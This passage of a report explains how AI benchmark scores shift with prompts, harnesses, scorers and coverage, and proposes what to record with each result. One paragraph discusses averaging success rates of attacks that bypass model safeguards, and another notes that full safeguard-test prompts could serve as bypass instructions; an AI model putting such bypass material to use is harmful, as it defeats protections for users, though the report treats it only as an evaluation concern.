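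The same analysis shows that time horizon estimates also depend on the fitted curve and the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the model's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record was now strictly better. This happened because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the original estimate by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the estimates for most other models changed by only 5% to 10%.

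Most of METR's alternative analyses gave results within the published confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### Two testers who nearly agree

Results from different testers can also agree closely. OpenAI reported 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% on the same test for its Intelligence Index. The test has 66 tasks, so the gap is less than one task.

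| Model | OpenAI's launch table | Intelligence Index | Coding Agent Index, in Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% | 37% |

Artificial Analysis ran each task three times. With 198 attempts, chance variation between runs gives Astra's score a standard error of at most 3.5 points, so differences of 3 or 4 points between testers would not be surprising.

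Astra scores higher than Sol whichever of these sources are used, because Astra's lowest score is 16 points above Sol's highest. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 could be 0.2 points (56% in Codex against 55.8% in OpenAI's table) or 7.1 points (59.1% against 52.0%). Comparing the leading model's lowest score with the other model's highest is a quick way to check whether a gap exceeds the known drift. This check works only if the available results cover the protocol differences that matter. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness moved Astra's score by as much as 81 points, so two results from one harness would have given false reassurance.

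### Anchor models

An anchor model is one that both studies tested. In this invented example, study 1 tests A, study 2 tests B, and both test C:

| Model | Study 1 | Study 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 74 | – |
| B | – | 78 |
| C (anchor) | 70 | 76 |

B scored 4 points higher in study 2 than A did in study 1. But C, the anchor, scored 6 points higher in study 2 than in study 1, so study 2 was probably easier. A scored 4 points above C in study 1 and B scored 2 points above C in study 2, so relative to C, A is ahead of B by 2 points.

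Subtracting the anchor's score removes each study's shared prompt effect, but it brings in the anchor's own interaction with each prompt. Four interactions now affect the result. With the standard deviations from the start of this section, the uncertainty is

√(4 × 2²) = 4.0 points

One anchor therefore reduces the standard deviation from 5.1 points to 4.0, still well above the 2.8 of a shared prompt. With k anchors whose interactions are independent, it is

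√[2 × 2² × (1 + 1/k)]

or 3.2 points for four anchors. If the interaction had a larger standard deviation than the shared effect, adjusting by a single anchor would make the comparison less accurate than leaving the scores alone.

Now suppose that the template in study 2 makes C write "the second option" where the scoring rule expects a letter, which lowers its score by 6 points. C then scores 70 in both studies, so the two tests appear equally hard. B is 8 points above the anchor and A is 4 above it, so B seems better by 4 points. This reverses the conclusion, although A and B gave the same answers as before. A second anchor that scored 6 points higher in study 2 would reveal the problem, because the two anchors would give different estimates of how much easier the test was. If both anchors came from the same model family, they might both answer in the wrong format, and comparing them would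 not reveal the problem.

METR's data contain a real case of disagreeing anchors. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has an estimate of 173 minutes on the old suite and none on the new one. Set against GPT-5's new estimate of 214 minutes, it looks like the weaker model, but on the old suite it was ahead by 173 to 138. We can try to convert its estimate to the new suite by multiplying it by an anchor's change:

| Anchor | Factor | Converted estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
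| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.11 | 192 minutes |
| o3 | 1.29 | 223 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 1.55 | 268 minutes |

The model's estimate is above GPT-5's 214 minutes with two anchors and below it with one. The old suite gives the better comparison because METR tested both models on it, but even there the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

Anchors can also be used to check a change of software. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both its old and new evaluation software. The time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and that of o3 fell from 94 to 78. In paired tests on the individual tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in the old software. On the new task suite, however, the time horizons of three models, including o3 and GPT-4o, barely differed between the old and new software, so METR had some grounds for treating the software as a minor cause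 of the revisions.

If both studies kept their models' answers, rescoring all the answers with one scorer removes differences in scoring better than an anchor adjustment does, because it needs no assumption about how the scorers treat different models. METR could correct its curve in the same way because it had kept the result of every attempt. Rescoring can't remove differences in how the studies obtained the answers, such as the prompt, the harness or a limit on answer length.

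### Why rankings sometimes survive

A change preserves the ranking of models if it shifts all their results by the same amount, or if the gaps between models are larger than the differences in how the change affects them. METR's seven models kept their order on the new suite, although individual estimates changed by up to 57%. Their time horizons range from a few minutes to more than five hours, so it would have taken a much larger change to reorder most of them. The two versions of GPT-4 are closer together, only 0.1 minutes apart on the new suite.

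Errors in an answer key can lower scores without changing the order. Suppose that 30% of the keys are wrong, that the errors are spread evenly over easy and hard problems, and that no model happens to give the wrong answer in the key. A model that solves a share s of the problems then scores 0.7 × s:

| Model | Score with the faulty keys | Score with corrected keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger | 56% | 80% |
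| Weaker | 42% | 60% |

The stronger model leads by 14 points on one version and 20 on the other. But comparing its old score (56) with the weaker model's new score (60) puts the two models in the wrong order. The corrections to FrontierMath seem to have had a similar effect. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement, says that they raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

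Rankings are less reliable for models with similar scores, or when a change affects one model more than another. On the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the order of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 depends on the harness:

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each company's own software | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| Terminus 2 | 78.2% | 80.4% |

The leaderboard's margins are around 2 points per score, so neither order is well established. Small revisions to the tasks can also matter. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* reports that the developers of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, revised 20 and added none between versions 3.0 and 4.0. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reports 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Fable 5. On version 4.0, OpenAI's table reports 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44.5% for Fable 5. Different testers produced the two sets of scores, so the revision may not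 explain the whole change.

Limits can affect one model much more than another. OpenAI reports that, on a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0% on this test, so it leads in both cases, but its score is about seven times Sol's in the first and about three times Sol's in the second.

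Two scorers can also produce matching rankings without agreeing on individual answers. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which two scoring methods could rank the systems identically while their agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. They add that researchers usually check such agreement on older systems. It may not carry over to new systems, which may be closer together or differ in ways that a judge handles badly.

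### Copied scores and meta-analyses

Many comparison tables copy scores from developers' announcements. At one point, LLM Stats' *Terminal-Bench 2.0* listed 25 models, all with self-reported scores that nobody had verified. GPT-5.3 Codex led the list with 77.3%. The newer GPT-5.5 would look worse than GPT-5.3 Codex if the table used Vals AI's result of 73.2%, but better if it used OpenAI's own 82.7%.

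A table can reduce this risk by showing where each score comes from. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) plots two scores for some Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, one from OpenAI's report and one from Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 88.8%, leads Claude Mythos 5 by 4.5 points on OpenAI's figures, but by 0.8 points when the Mythos score comes from Anthropic's harness.

Developers' own tables mix protocols too. OpenAI's launch table for Astra has 27 rows that include another company's model. In seven of them, footnotes disclose that the columns differ in more than the model named at the top:

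| Test | Disclosed difference |
| --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra used a different harness |
| BenchCAD | Claude's scores come from a test with three modifications |
| FrontierCode (two rows) | Astra received extra instructions about writing clean code |
| ExploitGym | The OpenAI models had no six-hour limit, and Fable's scores come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Fable's score comes from Mythos |
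| HealthBench Professional | Opus 5 answered where the provider's safeguards made Fable 5.1 refuse |

Some of these differences matter little. OpenAI says that the ExploitGym time limit has little effect on its models. But on the longer version of FrontierCode, Astra's 64.5% and Fable 5's 64.9% are so close that the extra instructions could have changed which model scored higher. One table isn't enough to establish how common such differences are across the field, and the figure of seven in 27 includes only those that OpenAI disclosed.

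Protocol differences also affect meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies into one estimate. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety but did not calculate a combined effect, because the studies used different tests, judges and threat models. They also avoided comparing numbers across papers when protocol differences meant the papers measured different quantities. They don't report how often that happened.

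Their example of attacks that try to bypass a model's safeguards shows why averaging would mislead. Attacks succeed more often when the attacker gets more attempts, so averaging the results of a ten-attempt test and a 100-attempt test gives a success rate that applies to neither test and is little help in judging which model is safer.

Combining differences measured within each study is safer than combining raw scores. If 20 studies each test the same two models, and each study uses one protocol for both, any effect the protocol has equally on both models cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The remaining variation between studies shows how much the comparison depends on the protocol. A meta-analyst would normally give more weight to the more precise studies, which requires an estimate of uncertainty from each. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues, which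 found that only 16% of 445 articles about benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

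## What should be published with a result?

A published result should come with its protocol, scorer and coverage, and a statement of what conclusions it can support. Without these, readers can mistake a difference between tests for a difference between models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, which has published MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% from evaluators who used different test software.

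### What each field prevents

Each field in the record guards against a specific mistake.

| Field | What to record | Mistake it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt template | The exact text, with separators and line breaks | Blaming the model for points lost to a separator |
| Role and language | Standing instructions, persona, situation, language of the prompt | Taking the tone of an angry role-play for the model's usual tone |
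| Decoding settings | Temperature, top-p, seed, maximum length, reasoning effort, attempts per item | Mistaking a length limit for a lack of knowledge |
| Harness | Software and version, tools, retries, limits on time and turns | Crediting the model with work that the software did |
| Model version | Exact version, host and inference engine | Mistaking a host's hidden defaults for the model's ability |
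| Date | The days on which the test ran | Missing a silent model update |
| Scorer identity | Model or rule, version, instructions, scale, method of extracting a verdict | Mistaking a change of judge for a change in the model |
| Coverage | Intended items, scored items, reasons for the rest | Comparing models on different questions |
| Limits | The claims that the result supports, and those it doesn't | Applying an exam score to a different kind of work |

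For the first field, the evaluator should save the final text that reached the model, including any markers the inference engine added, not just a description such as "standard five-example prompt".

If the evaluator tried several prompts before choosing one, the record should include those attempts too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends documenting what changed at each step, why, and how the change affected results. Readers can then see whether the evaluator fixed a confusing instruction or kept trying prompts until the score went up.

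A metric's name may not specify how it was calculated either. Perplexity, for example, measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues calculated it for Llama-2-7B in two ways from the same total prediction error. They got 5.47 when they divided the error by the number of tokens and 8.79 when they divided it by the number of words. A reader who compared one model's per-word perplexity with another's per-token perplexity could easily be wrong about which model predicts better.

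### Answers without a score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 chemistry questions. The scorer marks 900 of the answers, 720 of them as correct. The model scores 80% on the marked answers (720/900), and coverage is 90% (900/1,000).

Nobody knows how many of the other 100 answers would have been right. If none were, the model got 720 of 1,000, or 72%. If all were, it got 820, or 82%. In general, if c is the coverage and s is the score on scored items, the share of all items that the model would get right lies between

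c × s and c × s + (1 − c)

The width of this range always equals the share of items without a score, which is ten points here.

A confidence interval doesn't account for items that have no score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, which gives a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. If a model gets 720 of 900 scored items right, the interval runs from 77.4% to 82.6%. That interval covers only chance error on questions like those 900. If the full test has 1,000 items and the 100 without scores are all wrong, the share right is 72%, well below the interval.

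Knowing why answers have no score can narrow the range. Suppose that 60 of the 100 unscored answers contain no letter for the scoring rule to find, 30 are refusals, and ten hit the length limit. Someone reads the 60 and finds that 24 are right and 36 are wrong. The model now has 744 right out of 960, or 77.5%, and the range for all 1,000 items shrinks to between 74.4% and 78.4%. The score fell because the model was right less often on those 60 questions than on the 900 already scored.

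An evaluator can't recover an answer by reading a refusal. If the evaluator wants to know how often users would get a right answer, refusals and cut-off replies count as failures and the result is 74.4%. If the evaluator wants to know what the model knows, they can only give the range, although rerunning the ten cut-off questions with a higher limit could narrow it.

### When two models leave different gaps

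Missing scores do more harm in a comparison. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 questions are easy and 200 are hard, and models A and B would each get 85% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. Each model would then get 680 + 80 = 760 questions right, or 76%.

The scorer can mark every answer from B. On 100 of the hard questions, A refuses or answers in a form the scorer can't read. A gets 680 of the easy questions and 40 of the remaining hard ones right, which is the 720 out of 900 given earlier.

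| Treatment of unscored items | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 80% | 76% |
| Count them as wrong | 72% | 76% |
| Use only items with scores for both models | 80% | 80% |
| Give the range for all 1,000 items | 72% to 82% | 76% |

Dropping the unscored items puts A ahead by four points, because A's score then leaves out questions that still count towards B's. Counting them as wrong puts B ahead by four points. Marking an item wrong is fair if A refused to answer, at least for a user who needed an answer, but not if A answered correctly in an unexpected form.

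Using only the shared items gives the right conclusion in this example because A's missing answers were no better or worse than its other answers to hard questions. If A had refused only questions it would have got wrong, and B's mistakes were unrelated to A's, A would have led by about four points on the shared items. The range requires no assumption about the missing answers. It includes B's score, so this test can't show which model knows more.

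Software can treat missing scores as wrong answers without notifying the user. Batzner and colleagues provide a program that converts logs from lm-eval-harness, a widely used testing tool, into their common format. When an item in the log has no numeric score, the program gives it a zero and labels it incorrect, so any accuracy later recalculated from the converted file will include that error. Stored logs should therefore record missing scores separately from wrong answers.

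### The Affective Passport

Chetvergov and colleagues designed a record of this kind, the Affective Passport, to accompany a measured profile of how a model portrays people, countries and other targets. It is a machine-readable text file in JSON format with 11 main fields.

| Purpose | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| Identify the record and the model | `artifact_type`, `passport_version`, `model_id` |
| Define the measurement and the scorer | `measurement_contract`, `target_directed_scorer_contract` |
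| Give the results | `core_affective_profile`, `vad_added_value`, `protocol_drift` |
| Give coverage and checks | `entity_bank_coverage`, `optional_validation_layers` |
| Limit the interpretation | `limitations` |

The `protocol_drift` field shows drift alongside the profile, so a reader who looks up how a model portrays a country can also see how much framing changes such portrayals.

A script builds the passport from files with one row per text. Each generation row holds the model, the target and its category, the prompt's identifier, the language, the role, the decoding settings and the full response. A scoring row adds the scorer, the three ratings, the judge's confidence and rationale, and the passages the judge relied on. It also has separate fields for refusals, abstentions, how well the text covers the target, and whether the software could read the judge's output.

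With these fields, anyone can recalculate the coverage and check whether the exclusions matter. When Chetvergov and colleagues compared the tone of whole responses with their attitude to the target, they left out 52 of 15,678 pairs, or 0.33%. The remaining pairs had an average distance of 0.240. Including the 52 pairs would hardly change this result. No distance on these scales can exceed √3, so the average would stay between 0.239 and 0.245.

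The scorer's identifier, `llm_target_directed_vad`, names the method but not the judge model. The study uses two main judges, so each row also needs a field for the judge's name. The project uses three rating scales, and Chetvergov and colleagues recommend that future releases store the scale's version with every score.

They also warn that people could misuse passports as political labels or as evidence of what a model believes. They advise publishing averages for categories of targets, with selected examples, rather than a ranking for each person or group.

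### A complete record

This is a record for the 80% score above. The model, the test and all the numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Result | 80.0% of scored items (720 of 900); between 72.0% and 82.0% of all 1,000 items |
| Sampling error | 95% confidence interval for scored items: 77.4% to 82.6% |
| Model | Larch 2, version of 14 August 2026, through the developer's own service; inference engine not disclosed |
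| Date of test | 21 September 2026 |
| Items | Basic Chemistry Test 1.3, all 1,000 questions, not public |
| Prompt template | "Answer the question. End with the letter of the correct option. {question} A. {option 1} B. {option 2} C. {option 3} D. {option 4}", with a line break before each brace or letter |
| Worked examples, role | None |
| Language | English |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0; top-p 1; no seed available; at most 1,024 tokens; low reasoning effort; one attempt per item |
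| Harness | The evaluator's own script, version 0.9; no tools; retries only after network errors |
| Scorer | String rule, version 1.2: last stand-alone capital letter from A to D; right = 1, wrong = 0, no letter = no score |
| Check of scorer | Two people read 100 scored replies and agreed with the rule on 99 |
| Coverage | 900 of 1,000 (90%); 60 replies without a letter, 30 refusals, 10 cut off at the length limit |
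| Check of missing scores | Two people marked the 60 replies without a letter: 24 right, 36 wrong; range for all items becomes 74.4% to 78.4% |
| Drift, repeated runs | Three more runs of the same protocol: 79.6% to 80.4% of scored items |
| Drift, other templates | Four other templates, one run each: 76.9% to 81.3% of scored items, with coverage from 89% to 94% |
| Evaluator | Independent laboratory; paid the public price for access; no financial tie to the developer |
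| Limits | Supports claims about English multiple-choice questions of this kind. Not evidence about laboratory work, other languages or open-ended answers |
| Log | All prompts, replies and marks, available to auditors on request |

The two drift entries took seven extra runs and could not have been filled in from the first run, however carefully it was recorded. An evaluator who hasn't measured drift should write "not measured", because an empty field could suggest that there was none.

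### What readers need and what the log should hold

Few readers will study 19 rows for each number in a results table, so the full record can go in an appendix. Beside the number, they need the details that could change their conclusion. For the invented result, one line is enough: "80% of scored items, 72% to 82% of all items; letter-matching rule; no tools; September 2026."

CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a similar layout in its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The scope and main findings come first. The appendices contain the results, descriptions of the benchmarks and about two pages on the evaluation setup. In the scope section, CAISI discloses that the report draws on both its own tests and scores from the developer.

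Different readers also need the same fact in different forms. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that displays public test results with warnings about missing information. The team interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about what they needed. The site's research mode shows which settings are missing, while the summary mode gives the same warning as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

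The log should include every final prompt, raw reply and mark, the scorer's full output, the reason each reply ended, and any errors, so that the result can be checked. Batzner and colleagues show why averages can't replace this log. They reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, the 2022 benchmark suite, and compared individual marks with the official ones.

On one test, the official run and the rerun followed the same recipe but used different examples, because the order of rows in the underlying data had changed. On another, the official log contained only empty replies from one model, all marked zero, while the rerun produced real text with low but non-zero scores. A reader with only the two averages would have seen an unexplained difference, or none at all. Even with the logs, Batzner and colleagues sometimes couldn't explain a discrepancy when the official record lacked details of how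 the provider had run the model.

### Existing reporting schemes

Many current reporting schemes derive from model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card is a short document about a model's intended uses, limitations and performance. One card may list dozens of scores from different protocols, so dealing with protocol drift requires a description of each result as well as of the model.

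| Scheme | Status | Requirements or recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary US guidance; first public draft, 30 January 2026 | Practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results |
| Network guide | Guidance for outside evaluators, July 2026 | Documented protocol, the same scoring for every model, a note of each prompt revision |
| ISED post | Canadian guidance | Purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and limits, conflicts of interest |
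| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code linked to the EU's AI Act | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |
| Every Eval Ever | Open data format, version 0.2.2 in mid-2026 | Source, test software, model, data, metric and score |

Public comment on the NIST draft closed on 31 March 2026, and the Network's July guide still links to the draft. The draft covers automated benchmarks, and NIST plans separate guidance for other kinds of evaluation. The Network's guide also leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and behavioural tendencies, which include several of the areas where protocol drift is largest.

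The EU requirements come from Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter, according to the Network. External validity means a test result also holds in real use, and internal validity means roughly that the result isn't caused by a flaw in the test. Both are properties of an evaluation, so a developer still has to decide which details will demonstrate them.

ISED's list is the closest to the record above. It includes the prompt and version of any LLM judge, the system and user prompts, the temperature, and how much people checked automatic scores. The main item it leaves out is coverage, although ISED warns that an LLM judge can miscount refusals.

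Unlike the guidance documents, Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition of researchers, uses records that software can check for validity. Each record must include the date it was created, but the date of the test, the decoding settings and the file of individual answers are optional. Neither the record for a run nor the entry for a single result has a main field for coverage.

The format has few required fields because its designers wanted to include older results whose settings nobody had saved. As a result, a record can pass every check with no information about the prompt or the temperature, and two valid records may be impossible to compare.

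STREAM is a standard for reporting evaluations in developers' model reports. Reuel and colleagues classify it as partial guidance on what to report, without a format for storing data from individual runs. An evaluator could use such a standard for the written report and Every Eval Ever for the log.

### How often the details are missing

Reuel and colleagues applied a minimal test to 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. To pass, a result's entry had to give the temperature and the maximum answer length. Entries for agents also had to give details of the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits. At least one required field was missing from 96.5% of the results. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. All the agent results lacked the plan and the limits.

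The database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

These figures describe what reached the database, which isn't the same as what evaluators published. Much of the data comes from papers and leaderboards, and a temperature given in an appendix may be missing from the database. Reuel and colleagues used records from Every Eval Ever, where one contributor, the research-paper site alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the runs. In 98% of the repository's rows, the service that ran the model isn't identified. The share of rows that identify it rises from about 2% to 27% if each of the 31 source formats counts equally.

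The 0.0% for developers therefore doesn't prove that they never publish a temperature. Reading the original reports for those 180 pairs would show how much information was lost before it reached the public data. The result does show that someone who downloads that data usually can't tell whether two scores came from the same settings. In another respect the test is too lenient, because it doesn't require the prompt template or the seed, so some of the 3.5% that passed may still be impossible to reproduce.

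The benchmarks themselves are also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in a list of 28 fields, equivalent to three complete fields. However, many of those fields come from benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark therefore had no card, and its low score partly reflects a gap in the database.

Missing details matter more because other evaluators don't routinely repeat each test. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these gaps may be due to chance, and readers can't tell which without the settings.

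### Objections to publishing more

Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. ISED recommends withholding a large share of the questions for this reason, and because developers can use released ones to generate similar training material. But the record above doesn't include the questions, since its template has blanks where they would go.

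Publishing even the template carries some risk. The Network warns that training on a benchmark's format can also raise scores. An evaluator can limit this risk by keeping a few templates private, along with the questions, and checking whether the model does much better with the public templates. To prove later that the private files haven't changed, the evaluator can publish a hash of each one, which is a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone edits it. Chetvergov and colleagues include hashes of their row-level files in their archive. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the private material can't be kept completely secret, because the test sends every question there.

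Some details are dangerous to publish or commercially sensitive. Full prompts from a test of safeguards could serve as instructions for getting around them. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the model's developer. The public version can still explain how the evaluators created and validated the questions, perhaps with synthetic examples.

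Developers may also want to keep a harness or an internal prompt from competitors. That is a weaker reason for leaving out the temperature, the judge's version or the number of refusals, which reveal little about how a product works. They should mark anything they keep private as "withheld" and give the reason. Readers can then tell a withheld setting from an unrecorded one, and avoid comparisons that depend on it.

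Record-keeping also takes time, and Reuel and colleagues note that few people have used forms that must be filled in by hand. But the test software already has most of the settings. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for the logs of three common testing tools, and Chetvergov and colleagues generate their passports with a script. People still have to check the scorer, explain missing answers and state the limits. ISED recommends matching the level of detail to the system's potential impact, so a team comparing two prompts for an internal tool might need only the one-line summary and a saved log.

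Losing the details of an evaluation can cost more than recording them, because the evaluation may have to be rerun. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting repeated runs or tests of agents.

The objection that metadata discloses the conditions without measuring drift is correct, which is why the record above includes results from extra runs.

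Automatic measures of drift can help, but they may not measure what the reader cares about. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) reworded requests in 15 ways and used another language model to measure how far apart the replies were in meaning and style. The average distance was 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.64 for the much older GPT-2 Large. This measure also counts two correct replies with different emphasis as drift. Some of the distance is sampling noise, because the replies were generated at both low and high temperatures. For questions with a right answer, the spread of scores across templates is easier to interpret.

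Disclosure doesn't remove drift, but if the model's replies are stored, evaluators can remove the part that comes from scoring by rescoring the old replies with one scorer. A laboratory that kept only its averages would have to rerun the whole test, and the model version it used may no longer be available.
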